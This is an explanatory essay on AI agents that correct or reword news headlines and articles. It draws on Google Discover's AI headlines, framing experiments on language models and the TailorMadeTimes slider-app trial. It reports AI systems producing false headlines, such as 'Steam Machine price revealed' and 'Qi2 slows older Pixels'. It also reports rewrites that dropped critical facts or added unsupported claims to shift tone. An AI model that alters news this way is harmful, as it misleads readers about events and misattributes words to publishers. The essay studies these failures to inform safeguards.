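In late 2025, some readers of Google Discover, the article feed on many Android phones' home screens, saw the headline "Steam Machine price revealed". The Steam Machine is Valve's living-room games computer. *Valve's Steam Machine looks like a console* (Orland, 2025), the Ars Technica article under that headline, reported that some analysts wanted Valve to sell the machine at a loss and make the money back on games. Valve's Pierre-Loup Griffais had ruled that out.

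Google's software replaced Ars Technica's headline with one saying that Valve had announced a price, and most readers would infer that the article gives it. Valve had not announced a price, and the article gives none. A note saying "This article gives no price" would correct the false claim, but restoring the original headline was the better remedy because Google's software had written the false one. Ars Technica had told readers in its headline not to expect a console's price, and the article supports that. When Valve did announce prices, they started at $1,049, which 80 Level, a games-industry site, described as well above what players associate with consoles.

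An agent that judged headlines by tone would have missed this fault, because "Steam Machine price revealed" is short and calm and contains no loaded words. The "don't expect" in the original headline sounds more like an attempt to sell a story, so such an agent might even have changed the accurate headline and left the false one alone.

The table gives an invented example of each common fault.

| Fault | Headline | What the article reports | Mildest sufficient remedy |
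|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | "City to close its libraries" | The council will vote on closing two of nine | Replace: "City council to vote on closing two of nine libraries" |
| Missing denominator | "Daily soda raises disease risk by 20%" | 6 people in 1,000 get the disease instead of 5 | Add "from 5 to 6 in 1,000" |
| Implied cause | "Runner, 34, dies hours after flu shot" | The coroner found a heart defect from birth | Add "coroner finds heart defect" |
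| Withheld fact | "The one city where rents are falling" | The city is Cedar Valley | Add the name |
| Inflated emotion | "Senator DESTROYS rival in brutal clash" | The two disagreed about a road budget | Replace the verb, or highlight it |

Every word of the headline about the runner is true, so the fault appears only in the list of what readers infer from it. Making that list takes judgment because readers infer different things. One method is to show a few people the headline alone, ask them what happened, and compare their answers with the article. A model can replace the people when there are thousands of headlines, though models are poor at predicting how people react to wording.

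Withholding a fact is a fault in a headline only if the reader wants to know it. Someone who has recorded a football match to watch later will be grateful for a headline that hides the score. Strong words are a fault only if the events don't justify them. "Massacre" may be the most accurate word for what happened, and an agent that changed it to "incident" would make an honest headline misleading.

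### Why the agent has to read the article first

Having a model read every article is expensive, because an article may be fifty or a hundred times as long as its headline and a feed can show dozens of headlines in a minute. Developers will therefore be tempted to have the model judge the headline alone. Zhou and Zhang (2026) tested what happens when a model does this in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*.

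The researchers took 30 real events and 30 invented ones and wrote five headlines for each: a plain one, one with a negative verb, one with emotional wording and an approximate number, one that put the event in a positive light, and one in the passive voice. Four Chinese models then rated, on five-point scales, how misleading each headline was and how severe the event was. They repeated each rating five times, and the main experiment produced 16,591 usable answers. The table shows how much the ratings of the other headlines differed from those of the plain one, and how much of the difference in severity ratings disappeared when the models also received the article.

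| Model | Negative verb: misleadingness | Emotional wording: severity | Positive wording: severity | Severity bias removed by the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | +1.06 | +0.65 | −0.47 | 75% |
| Dots3-note-preview | +0.85 | +0.88 | −0.52 | 80% |
| MiMo-v2.5-pro | +0.70 | +0.76 | −0.47 | 54% |
| LongCat-2.0 | +0.33 | +0.71 | −0.34 | 64% |

The shift in severity can be reasonable, because a model that sees only "Dozens feared hurt in horror crash" has no other evidence of how bad the crash was. But an agent that corrects headlines has to notice when the wording is wrong, which it can't do without something to compare it with. The bias that remained once the models had the article is harder to justify. If the reduction applied evenly, MiMo would still have rated events about a third of a point too severe when the headline was emotional.

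The ratings of misleadingness are harder to interpret, because a harsher verb for the same event may in fact mislead more people. Zhou and Zhang also used 29 pairs of published headlines, one objective and one manipulative, and every model rated the manipulative ones as more misleading on average. The ratings therefore reflect a real difference, but the reductions in the table are for severity only, so the experiment doesn't show how much the article improves the ratings of misleadingness.

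Positive wording matters as much as frightening wording. All four models rated an event as less severe when its headline was upbeat, so an agent that read only headlines would probably leave a reassuring one about a chemical leak unchanged. The models also rated passive headlines as less misleading than any others, including the plain ones. But "Protester shot during march" omits who fired. An agent that chose replacement headlines by its own ratings might come to favor ones that leave out who did what.

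The study covers only Chinese news and one generation of models. Its emotional headlines also contained a vague number, so the effects of emotion and vagueness can't be separated. It reports averages without confidence intervals, and several headlines described each event, so the true ranges may be wider or narrower. Some models already knew about some of the real events. Twenty people also rated the real-event headlines and found those with negative verbs 0.76 points more misleading than the plain ones. That difference is in the same range as the models', but the group was too small to show that models and people react alike.

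Zhou and Zhang also classified 63,926 headlines that three Chinese outlets published between January and September 2026. Headlines that relied on suspense or threat, or on several manipulative devices at once, made up 6.8% of those from Xinhua, the state news agency, and 17.2% of those from Jingchu Net, a regional site. They were most common in health news, at 25.2%. Numbers meant to shock appeared in 20.7% of all headlines. An agent that can't read everything could start with health stories and headlines that contain numbers, although it would then miss calmly worded falsehoods like the one about the Steam Machine.

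In a large survey experiment cited by Zhou and Zhang, Munger and colleagues (2020) found that clickbait did not measurably increase polarization, distrust or false memories. That is a reason for an agent to focus on headlines that state or imply something untrue rather than merely irritating ones.

### Softer words or a different frame

Readers often call a headline misleading because of its slant, even when the article supports every fact in it. Feroz and Kunst tested two ways of reducing slant on opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel. They used the ten headlines, out of twenty, that a pilot group of 121 conservatives trusted least.

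In the first experiment, 176 Republicans read the ten headlines with their one-line teasers. Each appeared, at random, either in its original form or in a version where OpenAI's o3-mini had replaced emotional words with milder ones. For example, "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate" became "Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act is a permission to discriminate".

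The milder words made no detectable difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the headline changed by 0.05 points, the sense that it told the whole story by −0.01, and openness to the column's point of view by 0.04. Participants did not find the softened headlines significantly less biased either. A separate group of 100 conservatives who saw both versions side by side rated the softened headlines slightly less biased, at 59.4 out of 100 compared with 63.1 for the originals.

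The second experiment used the same ten headlines with 176 conservatives and 172 liberals. This time the instructions allowed the model to rephrase whole sentences to fit "a conservative communication style", provided it kept the facts and the criticism. The model changed "is a license to discriminate" to "viewed as permitting discrimination" in the headline about the Civil Rights Act.

Conservatives rated the reframed headlines 0.37 points more trustworthy and 0.15 points more complete than the originals, and 0.34 points less biased on a scale from 0 to 6. Across both parties, openness to the column's view rose by 0.19. These gains are modest. The pilot group's average trust ratings for the ten headlines ranged from 3.38 to 4.01, so reframing would move a typical headline from just below the middle of the trust scale to about the middle.

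Feroz and Kunst had worried that liberals would find the new versions watered down, but liberals rated them no lower on any measure and trusted them slightly more (0.16). People who trusted the media least responded most, perhaps because they expected slant and didn't find it.

The experiments used ten headlines from one liberal outlet, all of which conservatives already disliked. Nobody has yet shown that the method would work on Fox News headlines for liberal readers, or on milder headlines. Feroz and Kunst asked people what they thought of a headline but did not observe whether they opened the article or changed their minds about anything.

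They also ran both experiments on simulated readers, instructing o3-mini to answer as a person with each human participant's age, gender, race and attitudes. In the first experiment, the simulated Republicans rated the softened headlines 0.44 points less biased, whereas real Republicans' ratings had moved by an insignificant 0.09. Five other OpenAI models also predicted clear benefits on all four measures. In the second experiment, perceived bias fell by 0.96 among o3-mini's simulated conservatives, almost three times the real drop of 0.34. Three of the six models predicted a liberal backlash that did not happen. All six also predicted that strong partisans would respond most, but strength of partisanship made no difference among the real participants.

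A developer who tested a headline rewriter on these simulated readers would have concluded that swapping words works. Newer models have since replaced all six and may predict people's reactions better. But GPT-5 did no better than o3-mini, and it made the largest overestimates on three of the four measures in the second experiment. Until newer models are shown to predict people's reactions reliably, developers still need to test rewriters on people.

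### When the edit that works changes the argument

The mild edit did not benefit readers, and the edit that raised trust changed the columnist's argument. The columnist had written that Trump's order is a license to discriminate. The reframed headline only attributes that view to some unnamed people. Anyone who opens the column will find it more combative than the headline suggested, and Feroz and Kunst acknowledge that this may undo the gain in trust.

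The model had instructions not to change facts in either experiment, but when other conservatives compared the versions, they judged that a factual claim had been added, removed or changed in 24.0% of cases for the word swaps and 38.1% for the reframed headlines. One swap used the word "criticism" in a headline about Trump, who had signed an order that, according to the teaser, made discrimination in hiring easier. The word suggests that he had only talked about the law, so the softened headline was less accurate than the original, and it gained no trust.

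Two of the standards for "misleading" conflict here. The reframed headline is better if both sides should consider it fair, since conservatives trusted it more and liberals didn't mind, but the original better reports what the publisher meant. For an opinion column, the publisher's meaning should usually prevail, because people read a column to find out what its author thinks. "License to discriminate" is an argument, which readers can disagree with without being misled.

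The agent can still help a conservative reader who asks for liberal columns without the provocation by describing each column in its own voice, for example "MSNBC column argues that Trump's order permits discrimination in hiring". This headline is calm, attributes the view to the column, and keeps the claim as strong as the author made it. Neither experiment tested a headline of this kind, so we don't know whether it would raise trust as much.

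News reports are different because readers expect their headlines to describe events. The agent can change a news headline's frame if the article contradicts it, as when the headline presents a road accident as an attack. If the article supports two frames equally well, the publisher's choice is not an error and the agent should keep it.

Greater trust also does not always benefit the reader. Feroz and Kunst did not choose headlines for their accuracy, and they warn that reframing would make a false claim more acceptable too. An agent should therefore check the facts before it changes the tone. Softening a headline whose central claim is wrong removes one of the signs that might have made the reader suspicious.

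### Readers' flags, volunteers and notes

In 2023 the news app Artifact, which shut down the following year, rewrote headlines only after a reader had flagged them as clickbait. That reader saw the new wording first, and everyone else saw it once enough people had flagged the same headline. A star marked each rewritten headline.

A flag is fairly good evidence that a headline is misleading, because people who complain about clickbait have often opened the article and found that it didn't deliver. The first rewrite served the person who had asked for it by flagging the headline, but everyone else got a default that strangers had chosen. With political news, a few hundred opponents of a newspaper could flag its accurate headlines until the software reworded them. A safer rule would require flags from people who usually disagree. X applies a similar rule to Community Notes, the corrections that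 its users write for misleading posts.

DeArrow, a browser extension for YouTube, instead relies on volunteers, who propose new titles for videos and vote on them under written rules. People can cite these rules in a dispute, whereas what a model classifies as clickbait can change with the next update. A volunteer may also have watched the whole video, which is the equivalent of reading an article before rewriting its headline. However, while popular videos attract volunteers within hours, a local council's recording may never get one. A volunteer who finds a comedian's joke title uninformative can also remove the joke for everyone who uses the extension, many of whom may have enjoyed it.

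*Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, proposes annotating articles without changing the publisher's words. One idea is to extend Community Notes to the whole web. AI would write short context cards next to doubtful claims, and readers would see only the cards that a large majority of people across the political spectrum would find helpful. Another idea is to underline misleading rhetoric and misused citations, with a one-line explanation for each. Readers could hide the kinds of flags they didn't want, and writers could run the same check to fix problems before publishing.

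These are sketches rather than products, but Forethought estimated what they would cost. A note on a tweet-length text might take 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and cost between 1 and 10 cents, which is little for a headline with thousands of readers. Underlining text in everything a person reads would cost much more. At 30 pages an hour, 20 sentences a page and five model calls of 1,000 tokens for each sentence, an hour of reading would use 3 million tokens. At late-2025 prices, that would cost at least a dollar, and tens or hundreds of dollars with the better models.

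A note lets readers judge the agent's objection for themselves, but it leaves the misleading headline on the screen in larger type than the correction. If the headline makes a false claim and people will only glance at it, replacing it is better, provided the reader has asked for that. If the headline is slanted, a note or an underline is better, because the agent is more likely to misjudge slant than a fact such as whether the article contains a price.

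A good label includes the reason. Artifact's star showed readers that something had changed, but not what or why, and readers who didn't know the symbol might have taken it for decoration. A label such as "Headline changed: the article gives no price" fits on one line, and the reader can check it by opening the article. Tapping the label should bring back the original headline, and if a reader does this often for one newspaper, the agent should offer to leave that newspaper's headlines alone.

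When a reader forwards an article, the agent should send the original headline and, if the reader wishes, its correction as a separate comment. If the agent's headline replaced the original, the recipient would assume that the newspaper wrote it, and would have neither the label nor the undo button.

### Google's "overview headlines"

Google rewrote headlines without any of these safeguards. Google (2025) announced in October that Discover would show AI previews of "trending topics" in the United States, South Korea and India. In December, Hollister (2025) reported in The Verge article *Google is experimentally replacing news headlines with AI clickbait nonsense* that some users were seeing AI headlines of about four words on publishers' articles. The first one Hollister noticed was "Steam Machine price revealed".

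Other headlines were worse. Android Authority reported that a PC Gamer article about the video game *Baldur's Gate 3* had become "BG3 players exploit children". An article that advised against paying for a faster wireless charger became "Qi2 slows older Pixels", which is false. Hollister found a few of the short headlines acceptable, such as "Origami model wins prize", though it left out the more interesting news that the winner was 14 and that the origami could hold 10,000 times its own weight. Most of the errors seem to come from compression. Four words are rarely enough to report an event and qualify it, and the qualification was the main news in the Steam Machine story.

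Google described this as a small experiment with the feed's design. A follow-up in The Verge, *Google's AI news bot is still confused*, found that the software had stopped replacing that site's headlines, but that its summaries now sometimes linked to unrelated articles. But in January 2026 Google told The Verge that the AI headlines were now a feature. In a statement quoted in 9to5Google's *Google Discover makes messy AI headlines a 'feature' because they 'perform well'*, Google said that an "overview headline" draws on several sites and "is not a rewrite of an individual article headline", and that the feature "performs well for user satisfaction".

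The first part of this reply is partly right. Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) explains that the AI titles belong to cards that group several outlets' articles on one topic. A line such as "Android Authority +11" replaces the usual single outlet name, and tapping it opens a list of the articles with their original headlines. But the card looks much like an ordinary news item. Its picture comes from the first outlet on the list, and tapping it opens that outlet's article. Readers may therefore blame the outlet for a headline it didn't write, a problem publishers also had with Apple's notification summaries.

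Calling a false headline an overview also doesn't excuse it. Valve had not announced a price, so "Steam Machine price revealed" would have been false however many articles it covered. The errors continued after the change of status. CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) describes a card headed "US reverses foreign drone ban" that promoted a PCMag article reporting the opposite.

Google's statement gives no figures for user satisfaction and doesn't explain how the company measured it. Even a careful measurement could mislead, because people who read a false headline about the Steam Machine's price and scroll on think they have learned the price, so they have no reason to be dissatisfied. A better test would be to ask readers what they believe happened and compare their answers with the articles.

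The AI label is too well hidden to help. 9to5Google found the warning "Generated with AI, which can make mistakes" inside the summary, behind a "See more" button. Readers should be able to reach the original headline with one tap, and they can, but only if they realize that the title they see isn't the original and know where to tap.

Google holds publishers to a stricter standard. The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed* notes that clickbait is against Discover's own rules. PC Gamer adds that Google insists sites shouldn't promise something "revealed" when the article doesn't reveal it, and may demote sites that do. Google (2026) listed reducing sensational content and clickbait among the aims of its February update to Discover. In October, Southern's (2026) *Google Tells Sites To Fact-Check AI Content Before Publishing* reported new guidance that publishers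 should check AI-generated material, including titles, by hand.

By March 2026, Google was also testing AI headlines in ordinary search results. Search Engine Journal's *Google Tested AI Headlines In Discover. Now It's Testing Them In Search* gives two examples from The Verge. In one headline, The Verge had reported that a tool marketed for cheating on everything didn't help with cheating at all. Google shortened it to "'Cheat on everything' AI tool", which omits that finding and could be mistaken for an advertisement. Google changed another headline to "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again", a phrase that appears nowhere in the article. Google labeled neither result, and its documentation offers publishers no way to opt out.

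Google has altered titles in search results for years, mostly by choosing other text from the same page. One analysis of more than 80,000 pages found that it had changed 61% of their titles. A search engine has a fair argument for this, because a page's title may be missing or may not show how the page answers the query. But a model that writes a new title can introduce a claim the page never made, which is much less likely when the software picks an existing heading. Google told CJR in April that it had no plans to introduce AI-written titles in Search, but would run similar experiments in future. It had also called the Discover test small about a month before making it a feature.

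Discover is moving further from publishers' articles. *Google Is Hiring To Generate AI Content For Discover* (Southern, 2026) reported job listings in October for teams that would generate and recommend AI content for the feed. At the end of November, *Google Wants Discover To Cover Topics No One Has Written About* (Southern, 2026) described an internal roadmap for a feed that could bring people up to date on events even when nobody has written about them. An agent would have no article to check such an item's headline against. It would need the material that Google's software had used, such as a court filing or a table of results, and could correct the headline only if Google showed readers that material.

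## Rewording articles to the reader's settings

Readers can check a corrected headline against its article, but if an agent rewords the article too, they depend much more on the agent's accuracy.

The best evidence on such rewording comes from TailorMadeTimes, a phone app that five economists built for research. According to *News Customization with AI* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2025), readers use sliders to make the news simpler, more entertaining, more positive or negative, or more liberal or conservative. A "Facts Only" slider makes it less opinionated. Only one slider applies at a time, and the app rewords every story to match without changing which stories it shows. *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rewriting the text for one reader from choosing stories or giving them new headlines, because rewriting may help or harm readers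 in different ways.

### From wire story to rewrite

The app took its stories from the Associated Press (AP), a nonprofit agency that supplies news to papers and broadcasters around the world. It added about 112 a day. OpenAI's GPT-4o and a smaller model of the same family processed each story in five steps, with separate instructions for each:

1. The model decided which versions suited the story. It could not make a story about death or terrorism more entertaining or more positive, and it wrote no liberal or conservative versions of sports and lifestyle stories. A pop-up note told readers why a version was missing.
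2. It condensed the AP article to about 300 words. This "Regular" version was the default.
3. It drafted the other versions from the Regular one. First it listed the sentences to change, with a reason for each. Then it reviewed the list and made the changes that fitted its instructions, which were to keep the event and the length the same and not to mislead, omit or invent anything.
4. An "editor agent", meaning the same kind of model with different instructions, wrote a headline and a short introduction for each version. It also wrote the push notifications, so a reader who had chosen More Positive got upbeat notifications too.
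5. OpenAI's moderation filter scanned all the text for unsafe content. If it flagged anything, the researchers held back every version of the story until they had reviewed it. They also reviewed the stories with the lowest suitability scores. Everything else appeared in the app immediately.

The screening in the first step prevents readers from getting a cheerful report of a bombing, even on request. That seems justified, because such a report would misrepresent the event, and readers learn from the note that the app has refused.

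Starting from a summary is harder to defend. An AP article could be 1,000 words long, so the summary might drop 70% of it before any slider took effect, and every version would lack the same details. A mistake in the summary could also spread to every version, and a filter for unsafe content wouldn't catch it. Research assistants compared rewrites with the AP originals during the study, but a commercial app with many more stories could hardly do the same.

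### How the fact check works

Chopra and colleagues also built an automatic check and ran it on all 59,092 versions from the study. The check compared each rewrite with the Regular version, not with the AP article.

1. A small model, GPT-4.1 nano, went through each version sentence by sentence and listed the factual claims. Each claim was a single statement that someone could verify.
2. The full GPT-4.1 marked some claims as core facts, just enough of them to give a faithful account of the event in a sentence or two. It marked the rest as supplementary, including any doubtful cases.
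3. Another program turned every fact into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings got similar vectors.
4. For each core fact, the software found the most similar fact in the other version. If the similarity was at least 0.66, the core fact counted as covered.
5. GPT-5 read the whole of the other version to look for any core facts that the fourth step had missed.
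6. Software separately compared dates, percentages and other numbers.

The similarity of two facts with vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The similarity score equals 1 if the sentences' vectors point the same way and is close to 0 if the sentences are unrelated. The researchers chose 0.66 as the threshold because it agreed best with people's judgments of 400 pairs of facts. In one story, the Regular version attributed a dispute to possible harm to "home-state industries, jobs, and programs". The closest sentence in the Less Complex version mentioned only industries and scored 0.59, below the threshold. GPT-5 then found the jobs and programs elsewhere in the article and counted the fact as covered.

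The check looked for core facts of the Regular version that the model had left out of the rewrite, and for core facts of the rewrite that the Regular version didn't support, which the model had probably made up.

| Version | Core facts kept: similarity alone | Core facts kept: after recheck | Core facts supported: similarity alone | Core facts supported: after recheck | Numbers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
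| Conservative | 88.4% | 96.8% | 87.5% | 95.9% | 99.2% |
| Liberal | 90.0% | 98.0% | 87.7% | 95.8% | 99.6% |
| Entertaining | 72.0% | 97.5% | 73.5% | 97.7% | 98.3% |
| Less Complex | 76.7% | 98.2% | 78.3% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| More Negative | 83.5% | 96.2% | 79.9% | 91.8% | 99.3% |
| More Positive | 82.3% | 91.3% | 83.2% | 95.3% | 97.7% |
| Facts Only | 86.4% | 96.2% | 87.4% | 95.8% | 99.9% |
| All | 82.4% | 96.5% | 82.0% | 96.3% | 98.9% |

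These figures are good, but they depend heavily on GPT-5. In the Entertaining version, similarity alone matched only 72% of the core facts, and the recheck raised this to 97.5%. That increase is plausible because jokes and metaphors paraphrase a lot. But GPT-5 rechecks only the misses, so this step can only raise a score. False matches go uncorrected, even though two sentences that differ by a single "not" can score as very similar.

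The two tone settings did worst. More Positive left out 8.7% of the core facts, more than any other version. For stories with five core facts each, that is about four facts lost in every ten stories. More Negative left out fewer, but 8.2% of its core facts had no support in the Regular version. The model apparently dropped facts to make the news more cheerful and added claims to make it gloomier.

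People may judge factual changes more strictly than software does. Even when Feroz and Kunst had a model swap only single words or short phrases, people saw a factual change in about a quarter of cases. The check of TailorMadeTimes also came too late to protect anyone in the trial, because it used GPT-5, which came out months after the trial ended. A commercial app could run such a check before publishing.

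### One story about government cuts in eight versions

In February 2025, some Republican members of Congress objected to parts of the Trump administration's cuts to government. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), under Elon Musk, was carrying them out. The app turned AP's report into these versions:

| Version | Headline | Wording of the first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | "Republican Lawmakers Push Back on Key Aspects of Trump Administration's Efficiency Reforms" | Lawmakers are "voicing concerns"; Musk is a "billionaire" |
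| Facts Only | "Republican Lawmakers Raise Concerns Over DOGE Government Reforms" | They "have expressed concerns"; no description of Musk |
| Less Complex | "Republicans Worry Musk-Led Government Changes May Hurt Jobs and Programs" | Some "are worried" |
| Entertaining | "Musk-Led Government Overhaul Sparks GOP Drama Over Cuts" | They are "raising eyebrows"; Musk's role is a "plot twist" |
| Conservative | "Republicans Balance Support for Trump Reforms with Local Concerns" | Their concerns are "thoughtful"; Musk is a "prominent entrepreneur" |
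| Liberal | "Trump's Government Reform Plan Faces Bipartisan Criticism for Overreach" | DOGE has faced "significant criticism" |
| More Positive | "Republicans Collaborate on Ambitious Government Reforms for Greater Efficiency" | They are in "constructive discussions"; Musk is "visionary" |
| More Negative | "Trump's Sweeping Reforms Spark Chaos and GOP Backlash" | They are "increasingly alarmed" |

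Someone who read the Regular version would think Trump's plan was in trouble with his own party, while someone who read the More Positive version would think the party was united behind it. Further down, the Regular version reports that Senator Katie Britt of Alabama has criticized cuts to medical research grants. The More Positive version says that Britt is committed to protecting research and wants "adjustments", and it describes legal challenges to DOGE as "national discussions".

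The More Positive version could still pass a check of core facts. It includes the reforms, DOGE, Musk's leadership and the lawmakers' worry about jobs and industries at home, although it now presents the worry as "valuable feedback". Britt's criticism and the legal challenges are supplementary facts, which a rewrite can drop and still pass.

The researchers tested whether readers notice such changes. They showed 1,169 people pairs of political articles, one Regular and one rewritten, without saying which was which. About 80% correctly picked the More Positive version as the more positive one, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was similar for More Negative, Entertaining and Less Complex, and about 70% for Facts Only and the two political versions. More Positive kept 91% of the core facts but still gave most readers a noticeably different impression. A fact check can establish that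 two versions describe the same event, but to find out whether one of them misleads, a developer has to ask readers what they think happened, as with headlines.

The political versions can also include different facts. In another of the paper's examples, the conservative version reports that inflation is still above its target, while the liberal version reports that it is well below its peak, and both could be true at the same time.

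Facts Only involves choices too. It dropped the word "billionaire", though the word is factual. In another example, a sentence that calls government spending "reckless" and the growth in debt "unsustainable" becomes "The government's spending has increased the national debt." This removes the opinions but keeps a claim about causes that someone who blames tax cuts would dispute. It also removes a warning about the economy that may have been the point of the article. The people who compared versions found Facts Only less negative and less liberal than Regular. The Regular version may have leaned slightly to the left, or milder criticism of the government may have read as less liberal because the articles came from early 2025, when Republicans were in power.

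*Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (2026) proposes a test in which the tester reframes an article in a known way without changing its facts, has a model undo the change, and scores the result against the original. As the title suggests, a model that recognizes a frame can't necessarily remove it. An agent should therefore store the publisher's text for its "undo" button instead of having a model reconstruct it.

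Tone can also affect how far readers trust an article. In *When AI Rewrites the News* (Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), 180 Americans read political news that a language model had rewritten in a neutral or an extreme tone, with balanced or one-sided framing. Another 45 read an original article. The extreme tone aroused more negative emotions, lowered trust and made even balanced articles seem biased. Telling readers about the AI raised trust slightly. These findings are tentative because only 45 people read each version, and the paper's introduction calls the effects of tone minimal. The model also left quotations out of some articles, which was not part of the design. An agent should probably keep direct quotations word for word, because readers take them to be someone's exact words.

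### Who wanted the sliders

In December 2024, Chopra and colleagues offered the app to 5,005 Americans on Prolific, a site where people answer surveys for money. A third heard it described as a news app with AI-written articles based on AP reports. The others heard that it also had sliders, which included either the political versions or Facts Only. Nobody's payment depended on downloading the app.

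Of those offered the plain app, 6.8% installed it and logged in, compared with 9.6% of those offered the app with sliders, an increase of about 40%. The rate was about the same whether the sliders could add a political slant (9.4%) or remove opinions (9.7%).

More than nine in ten people turned the app down either way. Those who installed it used it for about two minutes on the first day, and usage soon fell. iPhone users had to install a second app first, which probably put some of them off. The description stressed human review and factual accuracy, so an app that couldn't promise those might do worse.

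### The ten-day trial

For the main trial, the researchers paid people to read. Of 17,854 people who completed a first survey, 3,478 installed the app. They found out whether they had sliders only after logging in, so the sliders could not affect who joined. The researchers divided them at random:

- 747 people had sliders that included Liberal and Conservative.
- 718 people had Facts Only instead of the political versions.
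- 2,013 people, the control group, had no sliders. Each got one of the eight versions for every story, with no label, and did not know that other versions existed.

For ten days, everyone could earn a dollar each day they read at least three articles. They got nothing for using a slider. Ten more days followed without daily payments. During the paid period, all groups used the app about equally, averaging four minutes a day.

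The trial added the Facts Only slider in its second round, in January and February 2025. Chopra (2024), in *AI Customization and the Market for News*, registered the trial for October 2024, but that round got 1,439 participants instead of the 2,500 the team wanted, so the team ran another. Everyone with the Facts Only slider therefore read the news around the start of Trump's second term, whereas many of those with political sliders had read it around the election. Comparisons between the two groups should allow for this difference in timing.

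Readers with political sliders spent 37% of their time in the Regular version, 17% in Liberal, 14% in Entertaining, 12% in Less Complex, 10% in More Positive, 8% in Conservative and 2% in More Negative. Democrats spent 24% of their time in Liberal, and Republicans spent 25% in Conservative. Hardly anyone used the sliders to read the other side's version of a story. The 105 non-voters spent 8% of their time in the political versions and about half in Entertaining or Less Complex.

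Readers with the Facts Only slider spent 46% of their time in that version and 18% in Regular. Democrats and Republicans used it about equally.

After ten days, readers whose sliders included Facts Only were 0.19 standard deviations more satisfied with the news they read than the control group was. For readers with political sliders, the gain was 0.09. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, and 0.2 is usually considered a small effect.) Among people dissatisfied with the news beforehand, Facts Only sliders raised satisfaction by 0.23 to 0.34. Readers with sliders also rated the app as more accurate and trustworthy, but more complex.

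The sliders helped mostly by letting readers avoid versions they disliked. Control readers who got Facts Only, Regular or Less Complex were about as satisfied as those with sliders, while those who got Conservative, More Negative, More Positive or Entertaining were less satisfied. A plain, sober default would therefore have given most readers the same benefit without sliders. An app that made the news more positive for everyone without telling them would apparently leave them less satisfied.

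The sliders had no measurable effect on political polarization, whether in feelings about the other party's supporters or in positions on five issues such as immigration and gun control. Readers with sliders also did no better or worse on a 15-question news quiz. The polarization estimates were precise enough to rule out large effects, but the treatment was mild. Readers spent four minutes a day for ten days, and partisans spent about ten of those 40 minutes in their own side's version. Years of reading that version could have effects that this trial would not detect.

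### What readers want and what they click on

An agent that adapts to its reader's clicks may not learn what the reader wants. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan argued in 2024 that this approach can fail even when a platform sincerely tries to please its users. Capozza and colleagues explain that people's choices in the moment may conflict with what serves them over time. Someone may open every story about a plane crash and wish afterward that they hadn't, but the software would count each click as a request for more.

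Negative news is the clearest case. In a large set of headline experiments that Capozza and colleagues cite, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%. But when TailorMadeTimes offered a slider for more negative news, readers rarely used it. Control readers who unknowingly got the More Negative version spent about as much time in the app as those who got the Regular version, but were less satisfied. An agent that learned only from reading time would miss this difference in satisfaction.

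The trial doesn't fully confirm Kleinberg's argument, though. Control readers spent similar amounts of time on most versions, which looks more like indifference or habit than temptation. They also never had to choose between a gloomy headline and a plain one, and clickbait works by influencing that choice.

Readers' stated preferences are unreliable too. Taneth Evans, head of digital at The Wall Street Journal, has found that readers say they don't want personalization when asked about it (Roush, 2025, *The personalization opportunities at the WSJ*). Evans thinks new audiences expect it anyway. People may object to the word "personalization", which suggests surveillance, but like a button for simpler English. In the trial, readers' earlier complaints did predict which sliders they used. Those who found the news too conservative spent more time in Liberal, and those who found it too opinionated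 spent more in Facts Only. These links were modest, at about 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations.

Paying for news is usually a more deliberate choice than clicking on it. Capozza and colleagues describe a study in which Martin, Vasserman and Pfiffer examined which articles lead readers to subscribe when they reach a paywall. Readers were willing to pay for coverage of local politics and public health, and attention data badly underestimated the demand for investigative reporting.

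Readers' answers to satisfaction surveys depend on how the question is worded and how the readers want to appear, and few people answer surveys regularly. An agent that works for one reader can avoid some of these problems because it doesn't need thousands of replies. It can ask that reader now and then, "Do you still want it this way?"

### Defaults, labels and self-selected readers

Many people never change default settings. Regular was the default for both groups with sliders, so inertia may partly explain why readers with political sliders spent 37% of their time in it. But when Facts Only was available, readers spent only 18% of their time in Regular, so most of them were willing to move a slider. Readers experimented at first and then settled on one setting.

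A setting that someone chose months ago can also act like a default. Capozza and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment by Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman in which the pages people followed were more extreme and less reliable than the ones they said they wanted. When the researchers asked them to choose again, the slant of what they read fell and stayed lower.

The name "Facts Only" may also have helped, since few people like to think that they prefer opinions to facts. In the second half of the trial, control readers, who had no label or choice, spent 21% of their time in Facts Only, compared with the 17% that an equal split among six versions would give. Among readers who had a label and a choice, the share was about 50%. The researchers conclude that people have preferences but don't act on them until someone offers a choice. The flattering name could explain part of the difference but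 not all of it, because control readers who had complained about opinionated news used the app more if they were given Facts Only, even without seeing the label. A test with a duller name, such as "Fewer opinions", would help show how much the name matters.

Daily payments kept people reading during the first ten days, so the time shares from that period include readers who might otherwise have left. After the payments stopped, 390 of the 747 people with political sliders and 499 of the 718 with Facts Only still used the app. They chose much the same versions as before but read for less time, as did the control group. Sliders made people more satisfied but didn't make them read more, so a publisher that depends on advertising has little reason to offer them, while a reader-side agent that sells no ads doesn't have that problem.

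The participants were not typical readers either. Only about one in five of those surveyed at the start installed the app. Each extra point of trust in AI, on a five-point scale, made a person about six percentage points more likely to install it. Of those who joined, 88% had been to college, and Democrats outnumbered Republicans by 43% to 24%. Somewhat reassuringly, trust in AI did not affect which versions people chose. But a browser that rewords pages by default would also reach people who would never install an AI news app, and their preferences may be quite different.

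### Is a partisan slider loyal to the reader?

Refusing to offer a partisan slider would mean deciding for adults how they may read the news. The reader chooses the slant, knows which way the text leans, and can switch the slider off at any time. The Liberal and Conservative versions also kept more of the core facts than the More Positive version did, and someone who would otherwise visit a partisan website at least gets AP's account of what happened.

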